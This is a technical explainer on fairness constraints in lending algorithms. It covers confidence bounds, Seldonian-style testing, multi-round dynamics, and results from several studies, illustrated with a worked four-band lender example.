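Hoeffding's inequality needs so many applicants because it allows for the worst possible distribution within the range. In practice, few records have a weight of 20. Suppose the four-band lender currently approves a random 5% of A's 75% band, and the candidate policy would approve all of it. The weighted gains in A then have a standard deviation of about 248 points, and the t-test gives a margin of 3 points with about 34,000 applicants. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses a third kind of bound, a version of Bernstein's inequality that takes account of both the range and the standard deviation. It does not assume a normal distribution, and for this policy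 it would need a little over 100,000 applicants. It is a reasonable choice for a lender that has enough records and does not trust the t-test.

This distrust of the t-test is sometimes justified. Suppose the current policy approves one in 500 people in A's 50% band, and a candidate would approve them all, which would lower A's mean gain by 11.25 points. Of 2,000 applicants from A in the test part, about 600 are in this band, and there is a 30% chance that none of them got a loan. The records would then show none of the harm, and the margin of error would not widen to account for it. If the gap would be 5 points without these loans, it is 16.25 points with them. At a tolerance of 10 points, the candidate would still pass the test nearly 30% of the time, although δ is 5%.

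A lender can guard against this by restricting the search to policies whose weights never exceed, say, 20. The candidate could then approve at most one person in 25 where the current policy approves one in 500. Unlike capping the weights in the estimate, this does not cause bias, because it limits what the policy may do without changing how the estimate is calculated.

### Other ways to train the policy

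ELF's trial-and-error search becomes slow when a classifier has many features, and splitting the records between training and testing leaves fewer for each. Three recent methods address different parts of the problem. Guo and colleagues use a faster training method, Bian and colleagues equalise decisions and outcomes together, and Cho and colleagues choose a policy and test it on the same records.

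| Method | Objective | Constraint | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | Lowest loss | g is at most 0 | The chance of returning a policy that breaks the limit is at most δ |
| Guo and colleagues | Highest mean reward | The gap in mean reward between groups is at most ε | Training approaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement |
| Bian and colleagues | Highest value among the fairest policies | No other policy improves one kind of fairness without worsening the other | The difference in value from the best such policy shrinks as data grow |
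| Cho and colleagues | Highest value of a main outcome | Other outcomes stay above a set share of their level under a baseline policy | The chance of breaking any of these minimums is at most a chosen level |

Guo and colleagues use gradient training, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective and adjusts all the parameters together. Their objective includes two multipliers, one for each direction in which the gap could exceed ε. After each adjustment, they estimate both groups' mean rewards with the doubly robust method. They raise a multiplier if the gap exceeds ε in its direction and lower it if the gap is within ε. With more than two groups, they apply the multipliers at each step only to the pair with the widest gap.

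In Guo and colleagues' setting, the policy maximises the same outcome that the limit compares, so the reward of the group that is ahead still counts positively until the multiplier passes 1. Beyond that point, they warn, training harms that group to achieve equality. For a lender that maximises profit and limits the gap in credit scores, any positive multiplier rewards reducing B's gains, because those gains have no value to the lender in themselves. This is another reason to add floors.

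Their proof covers the training's progress but does not certify the gap. It also assumes a maximum value for the multipliers. If the four-band lender's multiplier could not go above 0.004, its gap would stay at 11.25 points however small the tolerance. Because the training repeatedly adjusts the policy to its own estimates of the gap, those estimates will also tend to be too low. A lender can deal with both problems by using this method to search for a policy and then checking the result with ELF's test.

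Bian and colleagues measure two kinds of unfairness between people with the same features but from different groups. One is the average squared difference in their chances of approval, and the other is the average squared difference in their expected outcomes. They find the policies for which neither measure can fall without the other rising, then choose the one with the highest value, such as revenue.

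Bian and colleagues find these policies by multiplying each measure by a weight and minimising the larger of the two results. They repeat this with many different weights to find the whole set. Minimising a weighted sum of the two measures can miss some good compromises. Suppose three policies score (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on the two measures, where lower is better. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always has a weighted sum of 6, and at least one of the others has a sum of 5 or less, so the balanced policy is never chosen. Under Bian and colleagues' method with equal weights, the balanced policy scores 3 and the others score 5, so it is chosen.

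The method does not let a lender choose a tolerance, and it gives fairness strict priority over profit. Because it compares only people with the same features, it would also leave the four-band lender's original policy and its 16.9-point gap unchanged.

Cho and colleagues try to avoid ELF's split. They start with a fixed list of policies and calculate lower bounds on how far each policy keeps the protected outcomes above their minimums. They add random noise to each policy's worst bound and to the pass mark, then shortlist the policies whose noisy bound is above the noisy pass mark. They recalculate the bounds for the shortlist without noise, using a stricter error limit. The method returns the policy with the best main outcome among those that pass, or the baseline policy if none does.

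The noise limits how much any single applicant's record can affect the shortlist, so the shortlist depends only weakly on chance variation in the sample. A modest correction therefore makes it safe to use the same records again. With the amount of noise Cho and colleagues used in their experiments, the correction lowers an error limit of 0.1 to about 0.08. The lender then has to divide this lower limit among the policies on the shortlist, not the whole original list.

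Testing ten shortlisted policies on all the records is not necessarily more precise than ELF's test of one policy on 40% of them. With δ = 0.1 and a single limit, ELF's test has a margin of about 2.0 times the standard error for the full set, while the ten-policy test needs a margin of up to 2.4 times that standard error. But the lender can use more data to choose a policy, and has ten chances, instead of one, to find a policy that passes.

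The split doesn't disappear completely either, because building the original list takes data. In their application to text messages from a technology company, Cho and colleagues had roughly 1.2 million observations. They used all but about 13,000 to build a list of 2,949 policies, and could not reuse the records that went into the list to choose among the policies.

Their minimums correspond to floors, so a lender would need to adapt them to cap a gap between groups. A lender that uses them should also apply them to gains. A floor at 95% of a mean credit score of 640 would allow a fall of 32 points, while one at 95% of A's current mean gain of 21 points would allow a fall of about 1 point.

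### After No Solution Found

When ELF returns No Solution Found, the lender normally keeps using its current policy, which may itself break the limit. The lender should test that policy, which is easier than testing a new one because all the weights are 1 and there has been no search. The four-band lender could use all 25,000 records. If it measured the gap at 16.9 points, it could be 95% confident that the true gap was above 15.5. With a tolerance of 10, it would then know that waiting for better data meant continuing to break its own limit.

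The next step is to find out why the procedure failed. If no available classifier can meet the tolerance, the lender has to reconsider the tolerance or find features that give it more options. If the margin of error alone is wider than the tolerance, the lender needs more records or a more precise estimate. Otherwise, the search may have picked a poor candidate, or a good candidate may have failed the test by chance.

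Adding records from the smaller group narrows the margin of error most. In the worked example, the direct test has a margin of 2.5 points. Another 2,000 applicants from A would cut it to 1.9, while another 8,000 from B would cut it only to 2.3. To pass a tolerance of 6 points with a measured gap of 5, the lender would need a margin of 1 point, which takes about six times as many applicants from each group. If a few heavily weighted records cause most of the uncertainty, it is cheaper to approve more applicants at random in the bands where the current policy rarely lends. For the four-band lender, random approvals in the 75% band would also raise A's mean gain while the lender waited for the results.

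The lender should not keep testing new candidates on the same test part until one passes. Five attempts at δ = 0.05 could raise the chance of accepting a bad policy to almost 25%. A lender that expects to need five attempts can set that number in advance and use δ = 0.01 for each, which widens the margin in the example from 2.5 to 3.5 points. Between attempts, the people who train the classifier should learn only that the last candidate failed. If they also see its measured gap, they can start fitting the next candidate to the test records, and the guarantee no longer holds. Once fresh records arrive, the lender can move the old test part into the search part and test on the new records.

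It is better to estimate the chance of No Solution Found before collecting any outcomes. UMass' *Plotting*, a programming tutorial for Seldonian algorithms, shows how to use repeated runs to measure how much data an algorithm needs to return solutions frequently and how often those solutions violate the constraints. A lender can do the same with simulated applicants whose true gains it has set itself. If the procedure returns a policy in only one simulation out of five, the lender knows to follow up more applicants or wait longer before running the real test.

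Raising the tolerance after a candidate classifier fails the test does not invalidate the statistics. An upper bound of 7.5 points on the classifier's gap is equally valid whether the tolerance is 5 points or 10. But the lender learns nothing from the failure about how large a difference matters to borrowers.

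## What the limit costs in accuracy and profit

A limit on the impact gap can lower both profit and accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out to be correct. The two don't always fall together. When the four-band lender tightened its tolerance, accuracy rose at first while profit fell. A lender also needs data to show that its policy meets the limit, and this lowers profit further, because a lender that must prove its gap is below 10 points has to aim well below 10.

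If the four-band lender knew the effect of every loan, a tolerance of 10 points would cost it 6% of its maximum profit. With the 25,000 records in the previous section's example, ELF's search would accept only policies with an estimated gap of about 5 points or less, which would raise the cost to 13%. More than half of the lender's loss therefore comes from uncertainty about the loans' effects, and more records would reduce that part.

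### ELF on foster-care records

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the US foster-care system. A classifier used five facts about each person's work and education to predict whether they would have a full-time job after leaving care. Such a prediction could affect someone's later life, such as by influencing who received extra financial aid. The researchers altered the employment records so that the chance of having a job depended on race as well as the five facts.

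They also made up the delayed impact. A favourable prediction counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0, and the prediction weight α sets how much the prediction matters:

White young people: I = α × prediction + (1 − α) × (2 + noise)

Black young people: I = α × prediction + (1 − α) × (1 + noise)

ELF had to keep the average impact on each of the two groups at least as high as under the existing classifier, with an error limit of 0.1 for each group. In the main experiment, α was 0.9 and the researchers also required an accuracy of at least 75%. They ran 500 trials and checked the resulting classifiers on a much larger dataset. For comparison, they trained a classifier with no fairness constraint and used three existing methods to enforce criteria such as demographic parity and equal opportunity.

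In 500 trials, ELF never returned a classifier that broke a floor, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.6%, far less than the permitted 10%. Every other method always broke the floor for Black young people, and some always broke both floors.

To achieve this, ELF gave up some accuracy and needed more data. With 1,000 records, its classifiers were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for its rivals'. The difference shrank as the number of records grew. ELF returned no classifier with fewer than 1,000 records, and with 4,096 it returned one in 91% of trials. The accuracy figures cover only the trials that produced a classifier. In the others, a lender would have had to keep its old policy.

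The impact formula makes this test easier than it looks. Every favourable prediction adds the same amount, α, to a person's impact, whether or not they later find a job. A classifier therefore meets a group's floor exactly when it makes favourable predictions about that group at least as often as the existing classifier did. The rival classifiers, which were not required to meet the floors, must have made them less often about Black young people. A classifier that predicted a job for everyone would have met both floors. Loans are different because they harm borrowers who default, and the experiment includes no equivalent harm.

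The effect was also unusually easy to detect. With α at 0.9, a favourable prediction raises impact by 0.9, while the noise for Black young people has a standard deviation of 0.1. For the four-band lender, by contrast, a loan in the 85% band raises the borrower's score by 41 points on average, with a standard deviation of 80, so a lender cannot count on 4,096 records being enough.

Weber and colleagues repeated the test with other values of the prediction weight, α. ELF still broke no floors, but it returned classifiers less often as α fell, and in the harder cases accuracy dropped from 90% to 84%. At α = 0.1, a favourable prediction adds only 0.1 to someone's impact, while the noise for Black young people has a standard deviation of 0.9.

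### Whether a gap limit would have been feasible

Although the experiment used only floors, its formula shows when a cap on the gap could have worked. Let q_W and q_B be the shares of white and Black young people who receive a favourable prediction. The gap in average impact is the absolute value of

(1 − α) + α(q_W − q_B)

The first term is a difference that no classifier can change. The most a classifier could do to offset it is make favourable predictions about every Black young person and no white one.

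| Prediction weight, α | Gap with equal prediction rates | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With a prediction weight of 0.9, the groups' average impacts are equal if the favourable rate is 11 percentage points higher for Black young people than for white young people. With a weight of 0.1, the gap between those averages cannot fall below 0.8, so ELF would have to return No Solution Found for any tolerance under 0.8, however many records it had. The figures in the last column are optimistic, because ELF's classifier does not use race and can tell the groups apart only as far as the five facts allow.

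A limit on gains avoids the problem because the fixed difference drops out. The remaining gap is α times the difference in favourable rates, so equal rates close it at any prediction weight. Demographic parity would therefore have met a cap on gains in this experiment, even though the classifiers trained to satisfy it broke the floors. Those classifiers could equalise the rates while making fewer favourable predictions about Black young people than before.

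### Capping the gap in rewards

Guo and colleagues tested a cap on the absolute difference between two groups' averages, though not on loans. They turned three public datasets into decision problems in which a policy picks an answer for each person and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. The average reward is the policy's accuracy, so the cap limited the gap in accuracy between groups. They compared their gradient method with RobinHood, the 2019 algorithm that introduced bound propagation.

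The table gives averages over 30 runs, using past records of decisions made by a random policy. Each cell shows accuracy, then the gap in percentage points.

| Task and groups | Tolerance | No limit | RobinHood | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, by education | 3 | 52.6%, 8.6 | 13.7%, 2.4 | 52.1%, 3.3 |
| Drug use, by education | 5 | 52.6%, 8.6 | 50.1%, 3.5 | 53.3%, 3.6 |
| Income, by gender | 7 | 79.2%, 16.5 | 75.7%, 8.3 | 80.1%, 6.1 |
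| Income, by gender | 5 | 79.2%, 16.5 | 76.5%, 8.6 | 77.7%, 4.6 |
| Exam grade, by parents' education | 7 | 61.1%, 13.8 | 50.7%, 4.2 | 61.2%, 4.9 |

RobinHood's result in the top row is an extreme case of levelling down. Its accuracy on the drug-use task was 13.7%, while guessing at random among the four possible answers would be right about 25% of the time. It kept the gap between the groups small by being wrong about most people in both. When the tolerance rose from 3 points to 5, its accuracy returned to 50%.

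The gradient method appears to lose almost no accuracy in this table, and in two of the five rows it is about a percentage point more accurate than the policy with no limit. A limit cannot raise the best possible accuracy, so these differences must come from chance or imperfect training. The loss is clearer in the income task at a tolerance of 5 points when the past records came from less varied decisions. If the old policy had given one answer 90% of the time, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 70.9%. RobinHood did better there, with 75.4% accuracy and a gap of 4.8 points.

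The gradient method's average gap was also above the tolerance in six of the 15 combinations of task, groups and past policy in the main comparison. RobinHood's was above it in five, even though its procedure is designed to guarantee the limit. Some of this may be measurement error. The drug-use data contain 1,876 people, and the researchers kept 30% of them for testing. Even if the two groups are the same size, a gap measured on so few people has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish a gap of 3 points from no gap.

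Their test on prescription reminders, which uses 320,120 records, is closer to lending because the outcome comes after the decision. The policy chose when to send a message, and the reward was whether the patient collected the medicine.

| Policy | Women who collected | Men who collected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Best timing, no limit | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
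| Best timing with the limit | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

With the limit, women did 1 point worse and men 2 points better than under the policy without it. Both groups still did much better than under past practice. This is encouraging for a lender that wants to stop a new policy from widening an existing gap. But pharmacies had sent past messages as soon as the medicine was ready, and Guo and colleagues treated that timing as random. If people whose medicine was ready in the evening differed from the rest, the estimates for the new policies could be wrong.

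Helping the group that was behind also served these policies' main objective, because they maximised the same quantity that the limit compared between groups. A lender, by contrast, may have to make unprofitable loans to help that group. RobinHood's test on German credit records didn't examine this, because it constrained approval rates and left out what happened to applicants later.

### The price of fairness in one round

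Jabbari and Wang studied the cost to the lender in theory. Their *price of fairness* is the share of maximum profit that a lender gives up to meet a limit, in the worst case over all possible groups and lenders:

price of fairness = 1 − (best profit within the limit / maximum profit)

Requiring exactly equal gains costs the four-band lender 21% of its profit. Jabbari and Wang, whose limit is on levels rather than gains, prove that the share of profit lost in one round of lending can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

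This example uses the same reasoning as their proof. Two groups of equal size start with almost the same scores. Everyone in group B is certain to repay, and everyone in group A is just likely enough to repay that the lender breaks even on average. With no limit, the lender earns all its profit from B, and each loan to B raises the borrower's score by 75 points.

If the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, as the four-band lender does, lending to everyone in A raises the group's mean score by 30 points. To keep the means equal, the lender can approve only 40% of B, which cuts its profit by 60%. If it instead loses only 2.1 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, its break-even point falls to about 68%, where a loan raises the borrower's score by just 2.4 points. It can then lend to only 3% of B, which cuts its profit by 97%.

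The cost is so high because group A has almost no room to improve. A loan that breaks even for the lender barely helps the borrower, so the lender can equalise the groups only by withholding loans from group B.

Jabbari and Wang also prove that the loss of profit can be very large even when the two groups have nearly identical score distributions. Suppose 99% of each group have almost no chance of repaying, and the lender refuses them all. The remaining 1% are the people from the previous example. The distributions differ only in that 1%, but all the profit comes from it, so exact equality still costs the lender 97% of the profit.

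With no limit, group B's mean score rises by only 0.75 points, because 99% of its members get no loan. A tolerance of 1 point would cost the lender nothing. For groups this similar, the limit is expensive only if the tolerance is also tiny, and a gap of less than a point would matter to hardly anyone.

The paper gives conditions under which the limit reduces profit less. Group A's profitable applicants must bring in a reasonable fraction of the profit that group B's do, and lending to them, perhaps along with some inexpensive investment candidates, must be enough to meet the limit. Even in the best case, the lender is then guaranteed only about an eighth of its maximum profit.

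### Investing over many rounds

The limit's effect on profit changes when the lender sees the same people again. Jabbari and Wang describe the loss on early loans as a down payment, and they prove that simple investment policies can keep the long-term price of fairness low.

One such policy lends only to people who have repaid every loan so far. If enough of them keep repaying, they eventually reach the maximum score, where the model assumes that nobody defaults. Members of the leading group reach it first and their scores stop rising, so the others catch up. This part of the argument depends on the score having a maximum, so it would not apply to savings, which can keep growing in both groups.

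The proof also assumes that default is very rare among everyone the lender might approve. The probability of default must be below the leading group's initial advantage divided by a large multiple of the maximum score. With scores from 0 to 550, an advantage of 50 points and a multiple of only 10, it must be under 1%. The four-band lender's investment candidates all have a chance of default above 20%, so the assumption excludes them.

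A second theorem drops this assumption and reaches a price of zero by letting each person borrow many times before their score changes. The number of loans between updates must be at least

5 × (points gained by repaying + points lost by defaulting) × log(number of rounds)

With a gain of 75 points, a loss of 150 and 100 rounds, that comes to more than 5,000 loans per person between updates. The theorem also assumes that a loan raises every borrower's expected score, whatever their current score. These results show that investment can pay for itself in principle, but a bank could not use them to work out how long it would have to wait.

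A simulation in the same paper is more realistic in one respect, because it doesn't satisfy all the assumptions about repayment. It followed a million artificial people through 100 rounds of lending under four policies. The first maximised profit in each round, and the second lent wherever a loan would raise the expected score. The other two maximised profit while limiting the gap in mean scores, one allowing a small gap and the other none. The second policy effectively reduced the gap and earned the most in total.

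Both policies that limited the gap earned less than the winning policy, which did not. The simulation is therefore better evidence for lending to people who will benefit than for equalising group means. It also gives profit in the hundredth round the same weight as profit in the first and keeps the same borrowers throughout. A real lender has to pay for its capital in the meantime, and some of the people it helped will use their better scores to borrow from a competitor.

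### When a fairer policy also helps the lender

In their work on delayed societal costs, Valdrighi and colleagues asked the narrower question of when a fairer lending policy turns out at least as well for both the lender and the group that bears the greater burden of refusals. In their setting, a lender chooses between policies that put different weights on fairness, and each policy is then applied to the population it has created.

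For policies that reduce the burden on the worse-off group, the main condition is that lending to an applicant from that group at the lender's break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state less costly for the lender than refusing them would. If the lender counts only profit and loss on the loans it makes, this holds whenever repaying a loan makes someone more likely to repay the next one.

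Suppose repaying a first loan would raise an applicant's chance of repaying from 80% to 90%. For the four-band lender, the next loan would then earn an expected 0.5 times the profit on a repaid loan. The applicant has an 80% chance of repaying the first loan, so making it adds an expected later profit of 0.4 times that amount, with no expected loss on the first loan itself. Under this condition, ignoring fairness or giving it only a very small weight is never the best choice in the model.

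Policies that minimise the absolute difference between groups are the closest to a cap on the impact gap, but the argument is weaker for them because they can also reduce lending to the better-off group. For the argument to hold, the lender's later gain on the worse-off group must then exceed its later loss on the better-off group. The worse-off group must also not overtake the other, since the gap could then widen in the opposite direction.

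Valdrighi and colleagues tested both kinds of policy on the 2003 credit scores, with Black applicants making up 12% of the population. The lender lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. When the aim was to help the worse-off group, the cut-off stayed near 600 for white applicants and fell for Black applicants. Giving fairness a moderate weight improved the lender's later results.

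When the aim was to reduce the absolute difference, the cut-off for white applicants rose to 700. The later loss on this much larger group outweighed the gain on Black applicants, and the lender did best with no weight on fairness. The credit data therefore do not support the idea that capping an absolute gap pays for itself, at least when the gap is in refusals. The study did not test a cap on the gap in score changes.

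The benefit of helping the worse-off group depends on how much repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score. The researchers varied this increase while keeping the drop in score after a default at 150 points. The table shows how far the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 before the policy was no longer worse than some fairer alternative.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest fairness weight not beaten by a fairer policy | Cut-off for Black applicants |
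|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

These cut-offs probably overstate how generous a profit-seeking lender should be, because the comparison includes only the lender's results after scores have changed. It omits the lender's losses on the first round of loans, which arise when the cut-off is below the break-even point.

A loan to someone in the four-band lender's 75% band loses 0.25 on average. If repayment moves the borrower into the 85% band, the next loan earns 0.25, so the expected later profit is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19. Making the first loan gives better later results, but the lender loses 0.06 over the two rounds. If repayment moves the borrower into the 95% band, the expected later profit is 0.56 and the lender gains 0.31 overall. A third or fourth loan could change the loss in the first case, but the model updates the scores only once.

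It also assumes that the relationship between scores and repayment stays the same, and that the lender may use a different cut-off for each group. US law prohibits lenders from setting different cut-offs by race.

### How accuracy can rise because borrowers do worse

If a lender judges its policy by accuracy, the policy can appear to improve when borrowers become less likely to repay. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, which would fall to 20% after a default and stay the same after repayment. If the lender refuses the first application, its next decision has a 50% chance of being correct. If it approves the loan, there is a 50% chance that the applicant defaults, in which case the lender can refuse the next application and be right 80% of the time. Averaged over repayment and default, approving the loan raises the expected accuracy of the next decision from 50% to 65%, but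 only because a default would make the borrower less likely to repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in the 2003 credit data when they assumed that scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the weight on fairness increased, the lender approved more Black applicants who were more likely to default than to repay. Their average chance of repaying fell. The lender's later accuracy improved, but its later profit never did.

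A fairness measure that counts only the refusal of people who would have repaid can mislead in the same way. When refusal lowers scores by more than default does, a stricter cut-off can make some of the people it excludes so much less likely to repay that they no longer count as wrongly refused. The group's measured burden then falls even though its members are worse off. A lender comparing policies after scores have changed therefore needs to look at profit and each group's mean impact, and should not assume that a rise in accuracy benefits either the lender or the groups.

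## Lending over many rounds and checking the policy in use

A lender usually keeps a policy for years. In that time, borrowers come back with new scores, different people apply and the economy changes. Any of these can open a gap between groups whose gains were equal when the lender tested the policy.

### How equal gains become unequal

The four-band lender's policy with no gap approves applicants in the top three bands of group A. In group B it approves everyone in the 95% band and a random 9% of the 85% band. Both groups gain 26.6 points on average. Suppose that repaying a loan moves a borrower up one band and defaulting moves them down two, but nobody can move past the top or bottom band. Everyone then applies again.

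| Chance of repayment | A, round one | A, round two | B, round one | B, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 40.5% | 10% | 10.4% |
| 75% | 30% | 1% | 20% | 22% |
| 85% | 20% | 22.5% | 30% | 27.3% |
| 95% | 20% | 36% | 40% | 40.3% |

If the lender applies the same policy in round two, A gains 32.4 points and B gains 26.7. The gap is now 5.7 points in A's favour, which exceeds a tolerance of 5, even though the same policy closed the gap exactly in round one. Loans have moved many of A's members into higher bands, while the lender refused most of B's 85% band, who stayed where they were. To equalise the gains again, the lender could approve 60% of B's 85% band instead of 9%, which would also raise its profit. If it doesn't update the policy, it needlessly refuses good borrowers in B. A's higher mean also doesn't show that its bottom band is growing, as people who defaulted join those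 the lender refused.

A downturn can open a gap even if nobody changes band. Suppose every borrower's chance of repayment falls by the same 10 percentage points, which makes each loan worth 22.5 points less to the borrower. The policy lends to 70% of A and 43% of B, so A's mean gain falls by 15.8 points and B's by 9.6, leaving A 6.1 points behind.

ELF's guarantee covers neither case because it assumes that the world does not change. Weber and colleagues concede that this assumption may be unreasonable for long-term effects, since the records take a long time to collect and changes can compound in the meantime. A lender might gather applications for one year, wait two years for outcomes and then use the new classifier for two years. It would make its last decisions with that classifier five years after its oldest record, and learn their effects two years later.

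### Limits that apply over many rounds

One response is to include the changes in the model. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) treats lending as a Markov decision process, in which a person's current state and the lender's decision together determine the chances of each next state. The state is the bank's evidence about an applicant, kept as two running totals. A repaid loan adds one to the first and a default adds one to the second. A refusal can also add to the second, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay.

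The bank earns a reward in each round, equal to its expected profit minus a charge for risk. Applicants have a separate reward, and the limit applies to the difference in its average between groups:

|average applicant reward, majority − average applicant reward, minority| ≤ ε

The averages cover all future rounds, with later rounds counting for less. If the model is fully known and has a limited number of states, a linear programme finds the best policy. This programme resembles the one-round programme, with extra equations ensuring that the people in each state are those who started there plus those who arrived from other states.

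Wen and colleagues used the 2003 credit data to simulate applicants, with white people as the majority group and Black, Hispanic and Asian people as the minority group. They set the tolerance at 0.1.

| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Limit that ignores changes in applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Limit that allows for them | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of approval for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

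A policy that ignored the changes exceeded the tolerance by about 40%. Allowing for them reduced the bank's reward by only 0.3%. But an applicant's reward in this simulation is simply the offer of a loan, so the limit is a long-run version of demographic parity and likewise counts a harmful loan as a benefit. A lender could use the expected score change as the applicant's reward instead, but Wen and colleagues did not test this. They also chose several parameters by hand, including the harm from refusal, because they had no data on how applicants change over time.

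The average gap over many rounds can be within the limit even when the gap in one round is not. In the two-round example, the average gap is 2.8 points, which is within a tolerance of 5, but the second round's gap exceeds it. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, prevent this by applying limits separately at every step. Their limits are on approval rates and equal opportunity, and they don't claim to solve the problem of borrowers' well-being that Liu and colleagues identified. A lender could also limit the gap in score gains at every step.

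These methods require knowing or learning how borrowers respond. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, by Yin, Raab and colleagues, gives an algorithm that learns while the policy is in use. They prove that, with high probability, its total excess unfairness grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, each a fixed series of decisions. The bound on the average excess per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. This is useful for a website that can run thousands of episodes, but a lender whose episodes last two years would need another six years to go from one completed episode to four. The proof also assumes that people's responses follow the same rules throughout.

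### Which part of the gap the lender caused

Lear and Zhang add up each person's gains over all rounds and compare the groups' expected totals. They then split the difference into three parts with the help of two imaginary policies. One refuses everyone. Under the other, people move between scores as they would under the real policy, but each round counts only the gain they would have had if refused in that round. Write V for a group's expected total gain under the real policy, V₀ for its total if the lender refuses everyone, and V* for its total under the mixed policy. For each group,

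V = (V − V*) + (V* − V₀) + V₀

The first bracket is the direct effect of the decisions. The second is the delayed effect, which arises because earlier decisions moved people to scores where their prospects differ. The last term is the "spurious" part, which would have occurred without any lending. Subtracting A's three parts from B's splits the gap in the same way. (In the paper's own formulas for the gap, the first two parts each contain one wrong group label.)

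Suppose that in the two-round example everyone in the 95% band also gains 10 points per round for reasons unrelated to the loan, and nobody else does.

| Part of the total gain | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 59.04 | 53.35 | −5.69 |
| Delayed | 1.60 | 0.03 | −1.57 |
| Spurious | 4.00 | 8.00 | +4.00 |
| Total | 64.64 | 61.38 | −3.26 |

The lender's own decisions put A ahead by 7.3 points, but the unrelated gains in B offset more than half of that. If the lender looked only at the total, it would see a 3.3-point lead.

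The names "direct" and "delayed" can be misleading. The gap in round two counts as direct because the gains come from round-two loans, even though the gap exists only because round-one loans moved people between bands. The delayed part covers only the extra 10 points that people receive after an earlier loan has lifted them into the top band.

Lear and Zhang tested a policy with a penalty on the gap in total gains, using a simulated bank with repayment probabilities fitted to data from Home Credit and Lending Club. In all three versions of the simulation, the gap was smaller than under policies trained for profit alone, for equal opportunity or for similar score distributions, and profit was fairly close to theirs. Training changed the direct part much more than the delayed part. The bank could not observe the part of a score's change that was unrelated to its loans, which makes the test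 more realistic.

### When refused applicants never reveal whether they would repay

A lender that retrains its policy every year sees repayment data only for people it approved, so each year's refusals affect the data available for the next policy. Valdrighi and colleagues built SELLF, a method for training over many rounds, around their result on how this missing data distorts the measured gap. A model predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid, and SELLF penalises any policy whose gap, calculated with those predictions, exceeds half the tolerance, leaving the other half to allow for prediction errors. SELLF also penalises a policy for separating approved and refused applicants too sharply, so that the lender keeps approving some people it is unsure about and learns whether they repay.

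The lending simulation uses ten credit scores based on the 2003 data. A borrower moves up one score after repaying and down one after defaulting, and the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The limit is on equal opportunity, with a tolerance of 0.05.

Three fairness methods that calculated the gap only from approved applicants ended with true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, about the same as the 0.38 under profit maximisation. They could not have done better, because among approved applicants everyone who would repay has been approved, so that measure of the gap is always zero. SELLF reduced the true gap to 0.03. Each lender started with a balance of 1,000. SELLF ended with 1,246 and the profit-maximiser with 1,625, so SELLF gave up about 60% of the profit.

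A second simulation models admissions to a course that prepares students for an exam. It compares the groups' pass rates, so it comes closer to testing a limit on later outcomes. No method brought the gap in pass rates within the tolerance of 0.05, because the students' starting points influenced the results more than admission did. The gap was 0.12 under SELLF and 0.15 under the reward-maximising policy. A limit on the gap in outcome levels can therefore be impossible to meet even over many rounds.

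### Who gets the loans within each group

Palit and colleagues' simulator, Eutopia, also models who applies. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women using US census data and gives each a fixed chance of default. A repaid loan adds to the borrower's wealth. Further applications from a group become more likely when its members are approved or when its wealth rises relative to the rest of the population.

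| What the lender was trained for | Gap in mean wealth | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 1,181 | 7.50 million |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 1,087 | 7.44 million |
| Profit and a small wealth gap | 46.5 | 4.91 million |

These are averages over ten runs. The lender in the last row anticipated how its approvals would affect later applications. An ordinary learning method with the same objective left an average gap of 745 and earned only 0.37 million, so the objective alone was not enough to produce the result in the last row.

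Lending also spread differently within the groups. Under the three objectives that used equal opportunity, 15% to 26% of each group never got a loan. The share of women receiving a loan in a given period peaked at 5% to 7%, but fell to 1.8% when the lender penalised the gap in opportunity, while men's share kept rising. The lender could satisfy the equal opportunity criterion even as the number of female applicants shrank. Of these objectives, the one that raised the lower of the two groups' approval rates among people who would repay cut the wealth gap to 208, but a quarter of men and a sixth of women still never got a loan.

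When the lender penalised the wealth gap, almost everyone got a loan at some point. Palit and colleagues regard this as inclusive, which is reasonable in a simulation where defaulting does not harm the borrower. The four-band lender could reach everyone only by making harmful loans to the 50% band.

### What to track, and when

To check whether its own policy still meets the limit, a lender has to track what happens to its applicants, because none of these simulations can be used to check this. Some problems appear sooner than others.

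| When | What to track for each group | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Applications, scores, approval rates in each band, loan terms | A change in who applies or how the policy treats them |
| After 3 to 12 months | Missed payments in each band, and refused applicants' borrowing elsewhere | A change in what happens after the same decision |
| After the full period | The chosen outcome for approved and refused applicants | The impact gap itself |

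An outside auditor can also check decisions without waiting for outcomes. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a method that queries a deployed classifier until there is enough evidence to decide whether it meets a fairness tolerance.

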